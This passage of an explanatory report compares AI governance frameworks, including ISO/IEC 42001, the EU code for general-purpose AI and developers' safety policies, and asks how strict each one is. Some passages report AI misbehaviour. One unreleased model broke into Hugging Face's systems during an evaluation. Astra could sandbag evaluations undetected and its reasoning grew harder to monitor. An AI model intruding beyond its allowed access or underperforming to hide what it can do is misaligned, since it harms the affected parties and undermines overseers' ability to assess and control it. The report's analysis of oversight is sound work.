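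The organisation also chooses the scope. It may certify the whole company, a single product line, or only its work as a provider of AI services and not its work as a developer. It must put the scope in writing, and the certificate states it, so a buyer can check, but a press release announcing the certification may omit it.

### How the audit works

Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents, examine the scope and judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine a sample of records to check whether people follow the documented system and whether it works. If they find a major failure to meet the standard, the organisation must correct it before it can be certified. For a minor failure, it needs only an acceptable plan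 for correcting it. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

A certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a smaller surveillance audit at least once in each of the first two years and conducts a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the organisation stops meeting the standard.

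ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules for certifiers, who must use people who understand AI systems, their life cycle and their risks, and must allow enough time for the audit. ISO and IEC published these rules in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates predate them. A certifier can work without accreditation, so a customer has to look for an accreditation body's mark to know that anyone has checked the certifier.

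These rules address some of the dangers identified in the theory of certification. A certifier may not sell consulting on the management systems it certifies, and a separate decision-maker limits the influence of any one friendly auditor. But the organisation still picks and pays its certifier, and failed applications stay private. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies are unsure both which AI frameworks to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

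### What a certificate tells a buyer about a model

Suppose the developer in the example obtained its certificate in January, with the scope "development and operation of AI assistants for business customers". It releases the new model in June.

A buyer can infer from the certificate that in January the company had a working procedure for identifying risks, assigning them to named people and reviewing their decisions, and that it had assessed its assistants' effects on individuals and society. If the June model powers a business assistant, the company should have taken it through the same procedure. A company with no such procedure would probably have failed the audit. If something goes wrong later, investigators should find records of who decided what.

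The buyer can't infer that the June model is safe. No auditor tested the model, which may not have existed in January. The certificate doesn't show whether testers looked for weapons-related abilities, what they found, how much risk the company's managers accepted or which controls the company had excluded. If the company also puts the model into a free public app, that app may be outside the certificate's scope. The next surveillance audit might sample records for the June model or for another product.

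So a careful developer and a reckless one could hold the same certificate, if the reckless one applied its lenient criteria consistently and kept good records. To limit confusion, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to stop clients from using a management-system mark on a product, or in any way that suggests the product itself has passed. Clients also may not imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope. A developer might still comply with these rules if it answered a question about biological weapons by pointing to its certificate, as long as it described the certificate correctly.

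### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU code applies to particular models, and its signatories must report to a regulator. It has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All providers of general-purpose models can use the Transparency and Copyright chapters. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few providers whose models count as carrying systemic risk under the AI Act. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

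Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form that describes the model, including its design, training data, energy use and intended uses. It keeps the form up to date and gives relevant parts to companies that build on the model and other parts to regulators on request. Under the Copyright chapter, it adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. When it collects data from the web, it doesn't bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, and it respects website owners' machine-readable instructions against copying. It also takes steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works and gives rightsholders a contact for complaints.

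The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, which follow a model from planning to its use by the public.

1. Framework: the signatory writes a document that explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risk, and sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, an unredacted copy. It reviews the document at least once a year.
2. Risk identification: the signatory must always consider four risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
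3. Risk analysis: it gathers outside evidence, tests the model with methods that match the state of the art, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and continues to monitor the model after release.
4. Acceptance decision: it compares the results with criteria that it set in its framework and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it, and then assess the risk again.
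5. Safeguards: it adopts measures that hold up when users try to defeat them. Examples are filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and releasing it in stages.
6. Security: it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model) against outside criminals and insiders, among others. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download.
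7. Model report: by the time of release it sends the AI Office a report that gives its test results and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one.
8. Responsibilities: it decides who within the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the owners, and who provides assurance that the system works. It gives these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power.
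9. Incident reports: it reports serious incidents to the authorities within deadlines that depend on the harm, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment.
10. Documentation: it keeps records for at least ten years, and publishes summaries of its framework and model reports where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risk.

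Like a user of the NIST framework, a signatory sets its own threshold, but under tighter conditions. It must define its risk levels mainly by measurable capabilities, explain why the levels are appropriate and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also estimate when its models will reach the higher levels. The developer in the example could not leave biological weapons out of its assessment, and it would have to compare the result with levels already on file at the AI Office. Its testers' disagreement would be a reason for a wider safety margin. If management still chose to release the model, the developer would have to justify that choice in the model report.

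However, the code sets no numerical limit for any of the four risks. A signatory could write a lenient threshold and meet it, and the code's strictness would then depend on how hard the AI Office pressed for a better justification. Even commitments without numbers have needed interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis of the eighth commitment with a checklist for dividing up the four responsibilities. It concentrates on that division because clarification was most needed there.

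### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

The code requires developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk. The details of the two exceptions that CSIS named determine how easily a developer can avoid this requirement.

A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. The signatory has to show that the new model creates no materially different routes to harm, that it scores at most negligibly higher than the earlier model on quick capability tests, and that no known difference in design or abilities would increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could often qualify, but a new flagship usually could not, because developers release flagships for their greater abilities.

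The other exception applies when a signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of an outside test as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In principle, this makes it harder to accept the risk without an outside test, though the signatory makes that judgment itself.

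After release, the signatory must also give a sufficient number of independent researchers free access to the model to study systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. That access should include the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, since safeguards can hide what a model can do.

A signatory selects its own evaluators and could choose lenient ones. It is less able than a bond issuer to hide an unfavourable result, because its model report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office should therefore see unfavourable results, but the public may not, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

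### The EU code on marking AI-generated content

A separate, much narrower EU code covers the marking and disclosure of AI-generated content. The AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Commission released a first draft of the voluntary code in December 2025. Under the draft, providers would combine several kinds of mark, such as information attached to the file and a watermark within the content, because any single mark is too easy to remove. They would also give others a way to check whether their systems had produced a piece of content.

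A developer that follows this code helps people recognise what its model has produced. The code does not cover how capable or dangerous the model is. The developer in the example could mark every sentence its chatbot wrote, and the chatbot would still give the same help with weapons.

### The requirements side by side

| Framework | Object assessed | Who sets the risk threshold | Evidence demanded | Who checks | Consequence of failure |
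|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | AI systems and the organisation that runs them, as far as the user chooses to apply the outcomes | The user, subject to existing law | Internal documents, with no duty to publish them or send them to NIST | Nobody, unless the user hires an assessor | None from NIST |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system, within a scope that the organisation chooses | The organisation's managers | Policies, risk and impact assessments, a statement of applicability, internal audits, interviews and sampled records | A certifier that the organisation selects and pays | Correction of the fault, or else refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
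| EU general-purpose code, Safety and Security chapter | Each model with systemic risk, and its safeguards and security | The signatory, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office | A framework, state-of-the-art tests, a model report, incident reports and ten years of records | The AI Office, and independent evaluators unless an exception applies | The signatory can no longer rely on the code to show compliance, and the Commission can enforce the AI Act, including by fines |
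| EU general-purpose code, Transparency and Copyright chapters | Information about each model, and the provider's copyright policy | No risk threshold | A completed documentation form and a copyright policy | The AI Office | The same as for the Safety and Security chapter |
| EU marking code (December 2025 draft) | Marks and labels on AI-generated content | No risk threshold | Marks that software can detect, and a means of checking them | National authorities and the AI Office | Enforcement of the AI Act's transparency duties |

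## What do developers' own safety policies commit them to?

The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code all leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer that publishes its own safety policy makes that decision public. In most of these policies, the company promises that if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, it will have specified safeguards in place before going further. The strength of this promise depends on how precisely the company defines the capability and how easily it can change the policy once a model has it.

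### From threshold to decision

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold when it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

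In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. A model is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

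Suppose the developer with the disputed biology result followed this procedure. It would run automated tests, with warning levels set in advance, on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. The results would go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group could decide whether the model had crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study. If it had, staff would list the ways the harm could occur, match safeguards to each and report how well the safeguards worked. The group would then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

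OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and may decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Amendments to the policy go through the same process. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the clearer structure and the attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", since OpenAI mostly doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

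The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety policy defines "critical capability levels" in areas that include weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and requires a review of the safety argument before the company launches a model that has reached one. Meta's policy of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to withhold a model it rated high-risk and to stop developing one it rated critical. Under the August 2025 version of its policy, xAI would release a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs. These numerical limits make it easy to check whether xAI kept its word, but the MASK limit would allow the release of a model that lied in 49% of the tests.

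### The first model at OpenAI's highest threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time. Its framework requires it to halt further development in that case until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's April 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

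On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It was also dealing with a separate incident in which another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls.

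OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

It is debatable whether this counts as halting development. The pauses were burdensome, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But the pauses covered only part of the work, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, apparently without first amending the framework. Read literally, the rule is also weak, because the halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards. A more general passage on Critical models requires the safeguards to be working.

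The evidence OpenAI gave for release illustrates Stein-Perlman's point about assurance. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that it could underperform on evaluations undetected when testers told it to. The framework gives no figure for how many refusals are enough or how reliable a monitor has to be, so a reader can see that Astra improved on its predecessor but cannot check whether it met a standard.

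The episode also led OpenAI to start rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (18 August 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, added that nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated it. OpenAI itself said, more mildly, that it would "evolve" the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said the company was working on a framework to codify the practice. It did not say whether this was the promised rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, which leaves the April 2025 version in force.

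There is also a dispute about who runs the process. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined the lower levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. Under version 2, the company committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, so it would have to stop if it couldn't build them.

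Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February, ended that commitment. The policy, which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, includes a table with two columns for each capability threshold. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic uses the industry recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

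The columns differ most for the most capable models. One threshold concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats. Its recommendation for the industry is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. That would mean roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

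Anthropic's main argument is that safety is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. A unilateral pause could then make the world less safe.

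Anthropic (2026) also said, when it announced the change, that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. Anthropic added that politics had moved against regulation and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. RAND describes its fifth security level as "currently not possible".

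Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Every company that writes its own standard faces this temptation. Anthropic still made its own compliance easier by moving the hardest requirements into a column of recommendations, but it did so openly, and readers can still compare the two columns.

Every leading developer can make the collective-action argument at the same time, each pointing to the others, and then nobody stops. In the race model by Han and colleagues, promises produced caution when breaking them carried a penalty, but a promise that lapses when rivals race carries no penalty. The argument also assumes that a pause would not influence anyone. Anthropic originally hoped its example would lead others to raise their standards, and it credits the policy with doing so, since OpenAI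 and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The timing also counts against Anthropic. By its own account, the dangerous situation had not yet arisen and it had met the ASL-3 requirements without undue burden, so it gave up the promise before keeping it became difficult.

In Anthropic's defence, the earlier promise was less absolute than it sounded. A footnote in version 2 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. A pledge that a company privately expects to break also does harm, because governments may rely on it.

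### What version 3 added

Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest ones it uses internally, describing the possible harms, test results and safeguards. It must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose as much. It must also compare its practice with what it said in the previous report. If its case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees with a role in the company's governance) must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide.

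The policy also provides for outside review. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their view of its reasoning within 30 days. Anthropic may not choose an organisation with a financial interest in the company, and should avoid one that depends on AI developers' business to survive. The trust must approve the choice. These rules are a reasonable way to guard against a developer picking a friendly verifier. But a review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted too much for an outsider to judge its conclusions. In February none of its models required one, though Anthropic was running pilots. Since April the trust has been able to request a review at any time.

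A third addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic describes them as public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

Version 3 replaced a promise to stop with a promise to explain. The explanations help people who read the reports and give researchers material that the old policy never required, but they don't by themselves prevent a release.

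### A record of amendments

Anthropic amended its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Anthropic's board approves changes in consultation with the trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, along with a list of the changes. Readers can therefore see whether the amendments made the policy stricter or weaker.

Some of Anthropic's changes to its policy tightened it, such as the April 2026 amendment that gave the trust a veto over reviewers, and others loosened it. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one.

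The most awkward case came in May 2025, when Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic argued, coherently, that the main biological danger at that level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen because someone bypasses the safeguards than because an employee steals the model. But Floridi's definition of ethics shopping includes revising a standard to fit existing behaviour, and outsiders can't tell whether a change made just before a deadline was a sound correction or a convenient one.

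Changing a definition can matter as much as changing a promise. Anthropic calls a model highly capable when it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies them by 81. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Compulsory outside review and Anthropic's strongest promises about competitors both depend on this definition.

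### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a developer's commitments depend on what rival developers do. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains its competitor clauses and describes three scenarios.

- *Anthropic in the lead.* Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
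- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and will delay its own models until it does.
- *General upleveling.* Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a safeguard that is significantly better than its own and that it could copy at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

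These scenarios omit the one that Anthropic used to justify the change. In that scenario, three developers are within a month of each other and close to a highly capable model, and one of them is careless. Anthropic is not far ahead, and one competitor lacks strong safeguards, so neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic would still have to publish its risk analysis. If its argument relied on the rival's carelessness, it would also have to describe how its safeguards compare and get approval from the board and the trust. Since April 2026, the text has also included a statement of intention, but not a duty, to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

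A further difficulty is that developers keep their most capable models secret for months, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. When it is unsure, it will use its own best judgment, and a company under pressure has a reason to decide that the evidence is unclear.

OpenAI's framework, by contrast, contains safeguards that apply regardless of rivals, and a clause lets OpenAI relax them. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

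An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the word "meaningfully". Suppose an attacker tries to defeat both a lax rival's safeguards, which fail 90% of the time, and OpenAI's, which fail 10% of the time. If the two attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 91% of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they failed half the time, that figure would rise only to 95%, and OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival. But if the rival then improved until its safeguards also failed only 10% of the time, the attacker's chance of success would be 55%, compared with 19% if OpenAI had stayed strict. Relaxing therefore adds little risk while the rival is lax, but removes much of the benefit when the rival reforms. The clause contains no rule for restoring safeguards.

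OpenAI can also take rivals into account less publicly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group does not have to announce this judgment or name a rival for comparison, so outsiders might never learn how much weight it gave that risk.

Google DeepMind's wording is loose. In its 2025 texts, the company described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It set no standard of evidence for that decision and did not commit to announcing a change. Meta built a comparison with rivals into its highest threshold, under which a model was critical only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack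 possible, Meta's model would not meet the threshold, and the rule to stop development would not apply.

All these clauses respond to a real problem, since a safeguard achieves less when an attacker can use another company's model. Their effect on standard shopping is harder to see. A developer can cite its policy as proof of good practice even though the policy's strictness depends partly on the developer's least careful competitor. A customer who reads only "we will not release a model without adequate safeguards" cannot tell that "adequate" may mean somewhat better than that competitor's safeguards.

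### The policy and the compliance document

Since 2026, laws have also required the leading developers to publish a safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to write separate documents to comply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of laws on frontier AI. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its safety framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond current law. The company also says that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework inform its approach to reducing risk, which is a weaker claim than certification and hard to disprove.

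The word "baseline" suggests that the legal document is simply the less demanding one, but a comparison shows otherwise.

| Point | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
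| Risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Response at the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; no deployment while remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Clause on careless rivals | Yes, with conditions | None |
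| Amendment | Safety Advisory Group recommends, chief executive or delegate decides | Legal department oversees; two boards see material changes; OpenAI publishes the reasons within 30 days |

OpenAI's legal document would cover an attack that killed 100 people, but its voluntary policy would not count that attack as severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from the voluntary policy in 2025. The EU code then brought manipulation back in the legal document, although OpenAI calls its work on that risk exploratory and has set no capability levels for it. In cybersecurity, the legal document's top tier repeats the voluntary policy's Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt.

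Anthropic explains in its voluntary policy why it deals with legal duties in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. It wants to keep the policy focused on the measures it considers most important, and it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, whereas a statute may define the term by numbers. It adds that the voluntary policy may still serve some of its legal duties.

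Whether a promise can be enforced depends partly on which document contains it. California's law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so breaking a promise in that framework can lead to a penalty, while breaking one made elsewhere probably can't under the same law. OpenAI's instruction to halt at the Critical threshold and its pledge to stay ahead of a careless rival appear only in its voluntary policy. Anthropic's three scenarios also appear only in its voluntary policy, unless the company has repeated them in a compliance document. An authority might still pursue a company that broke such a promise for deceiving customers, but it would have to show that the statement misled them. Anthropic's own checks are internal reports by staff and a roughly annual outside review, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

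The legal and voluntary documents may not be fully separate. OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices, and the legal document refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of who decides on deployment. A regulator could argue that this makes the appendix part of the framework OpenAI has to follow.

There is a good argument for keeping OpenAI's voluntary policy separate from its legal document. If a company could be fined for breaking any sentence of its voluntary policy, its lawyers would remove the commitments it wasn't certain to meet, and the halt at the Critical threshold might be among the first they removed. But the separation also lets a company cite its ambitious policy to the public while answering to regulators only for the legal document. Even under the legal document, OpenAI decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, so an enforcer could more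 easily prove that it skipped a step than that it made the wrong decision. OpenAI can drop the halt from its voluntary policy if its chief executive decides to and the board doesn't reverse the decision, whereas it has to publish its reasons for any material change to the legal document.

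## Which framework asks the least?

OpenAI's legal document covers smaller disasters than its voluntary policy, but only the voluntary policy requires a halt, so neither is stricter overall. The same problem arises on a larger scale when comparing the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU code and developers' own policies. A critic who accuses a developer of choosing the laxest framework has to identify that framework.

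A framework can be lax in several ways. Its text may demand little. It may demand a lot while nobody outside the company checks compliance. Or outsiders may check but be unable to make the developer change course. Frameworks are often strict in one of these respects and lax in another, as two invented cases show.

### A model that helps novices build a biological weapon

A developer plans to release a general-purpose model on Monday. In its own trial, volunteers with basic science training got much further towards making a known biological weapon with the model than without it, and this time the testers agree that the help is real. The filter meant to block such requests catches only 60% of them, and the engineers need two more months to finish it.

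Under the NIST framework, the developer writes down its risk tolerance, the likelihood and size of the harm, its decision on whether to proceed, and the risk that remains for buyers and users. A conscientious developer would hold the model back, because it is supposed to show under the framework that the system is safe. A less conscientious one could record a high tolerance, release the model and still say it uses the framework. NIST would not receive any of these documents or impose a penalty.

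ISO/IEC 42001 produces more paperwork, ending with a manager's approval of the remaining risk, which allows the release to go ahead. The certifier may see this paperwork at its next annual visit if its sample includes the model, but the model may have been public for months by then. If the manager followed the procedure, the auditors have no fault to record. If nobody approved the risk, they can demand a correction and, in a bad case, suspend the certificate.

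How much a developer's own policy requires depends on the developer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares extracts from 12 companies' policies. Under OpenAI's, the model counts as High, and the company may not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A filter that misses 40% of requests would be hard to defend as sufficient. Microsoft's policy would probably put the model in the highest of its four levels, which covers models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled attacker. Under Meta's 2025 policy, the outcome would depend partly on what rivals had already released. METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. The company chooses what to tell the public, and the penalty for breaking the policy is mostly embarrassment unless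 a law applies to the policy.

A signatory of the EU code could not release the model as it stood if the trial showed more risk than allowed by the criteria it had already filed with the AI Office. To release on Monday, it would have to argue in its model report that a half-finished filter was enough. But the AI Office doesn't approve models in advance, so officials might first read about the trial on the day of release, or later if the company had sent only an interim report. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can then demand information, obtain access to the model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

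All this assumes the model counts as carrying systemic risk. A small specialised model trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ computing operations could give the same help. The Safety and Security chapter would then apply only if the EU designated the model individually, which CSIS notes it can do.

In this case, the EU code has the strictest checks and consequences, and OpenAI's policy has the plainest rule. The other two are hard to rank because NIST's text is more demanding on safety, while ISO/IEC 42001 at least involves an auditor.

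### A hiring tool that disadvantages one group

A software vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants, which it built on another company's language model. In the vendor's own test with equally qualified applicants, the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women.

The NIST framework has the most detailed text here. Fairness is one of its named concerns, and the vendor should test for bias and document the result. The vendor should also give applicants a way to report problems and appeal, be able to switch off a tool that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and tell affected communities about errors. None of this bars the sale, because the vendor sets its own risk tolerance and no outsider checks its work.

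Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor must assess the tool's effects on individuals and groups, and a manager may then accept those effects. The standard calls for less detail than NIST's framework, but a certifier may read the assessment and challenge it if it leaves out the women's results.

Most safety policies don't cover the tool. METR lists discrimination as a covered risk in only two of the 12 policies, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that only a minority cover it. The company that made the underlying model could follow its policy fully without learning that the tool existed.

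The EU code applies to companies that provide general-purpose models, so the vendor has nothing to sign. Discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and CSIS counts large-scale rights violations among the harms that the EU regime covers, but one vendor's biased ranking is unlikely to qualify. The AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk and sets binding rules for them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that an agreement in May 2026 postponed those rules until 2 December 2027. Until then, the vendor is subject mainly to ordinary discrimination and data-protection law, whichever framework it cites.

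| Framework | Weapons case: does the text bar release? | Weapons case: who outside the company finds out? | Hiring case: what does the text ask about bias? | Hiring case: who outside the company finds out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Only if the risk exceeds the developer's own tolerance | Nobody | Tests, an appeal route and a way to switch the tool off | Nobody, unless the vendor reports errors as NIST advises |
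| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, if the right manager accepts the risk | The certifier, if it samples the file | An assessment of the effects on groups | The certifier, if it samples the file |
| Developer's own safety policy | Yes in OpenAI's; some policies have no threshold | Readers of whatever the company publishes | Usually nothing | Usually nobody |
| EU general-purpose code | Only if the risk exceeds criteria on file with the AI Office | The AI Office, around the day of release | Nothing from the vendor | Nobody |

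### Why no single ranking exists

One framework is stricter than another, in the simplest sense, if it asks at least as much on every point and more on at least one. By this definition, the NIST framework with its generative AI profile is stricter than the framework alone, and the full EU code is stricter than any one of its three chapters. But the EU code asks more than NIST about biological weapons and less about hiring, so neither is stricter than the other. An ordering like this, in which some pairs can't be ranked, is called a partial order.

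A single ranking requires weighting the cases. Suppose a judge gives the EU code 9 points out of 10 on the weapons case and 1 on the hiring case, and gives NIST 4 and 6. If the weapons case counts for a share w of the total, the code scores 9w + 1(1 − w), or 1 + 8w, and NIST scores 4w + 6(1 − w), or 6 − 2w. The code comes first when w is above one half. A biosecurity expert and a discrimination lawyer could agree on every score and still disagree about which framework is laxer, because they might weight the cases differently.

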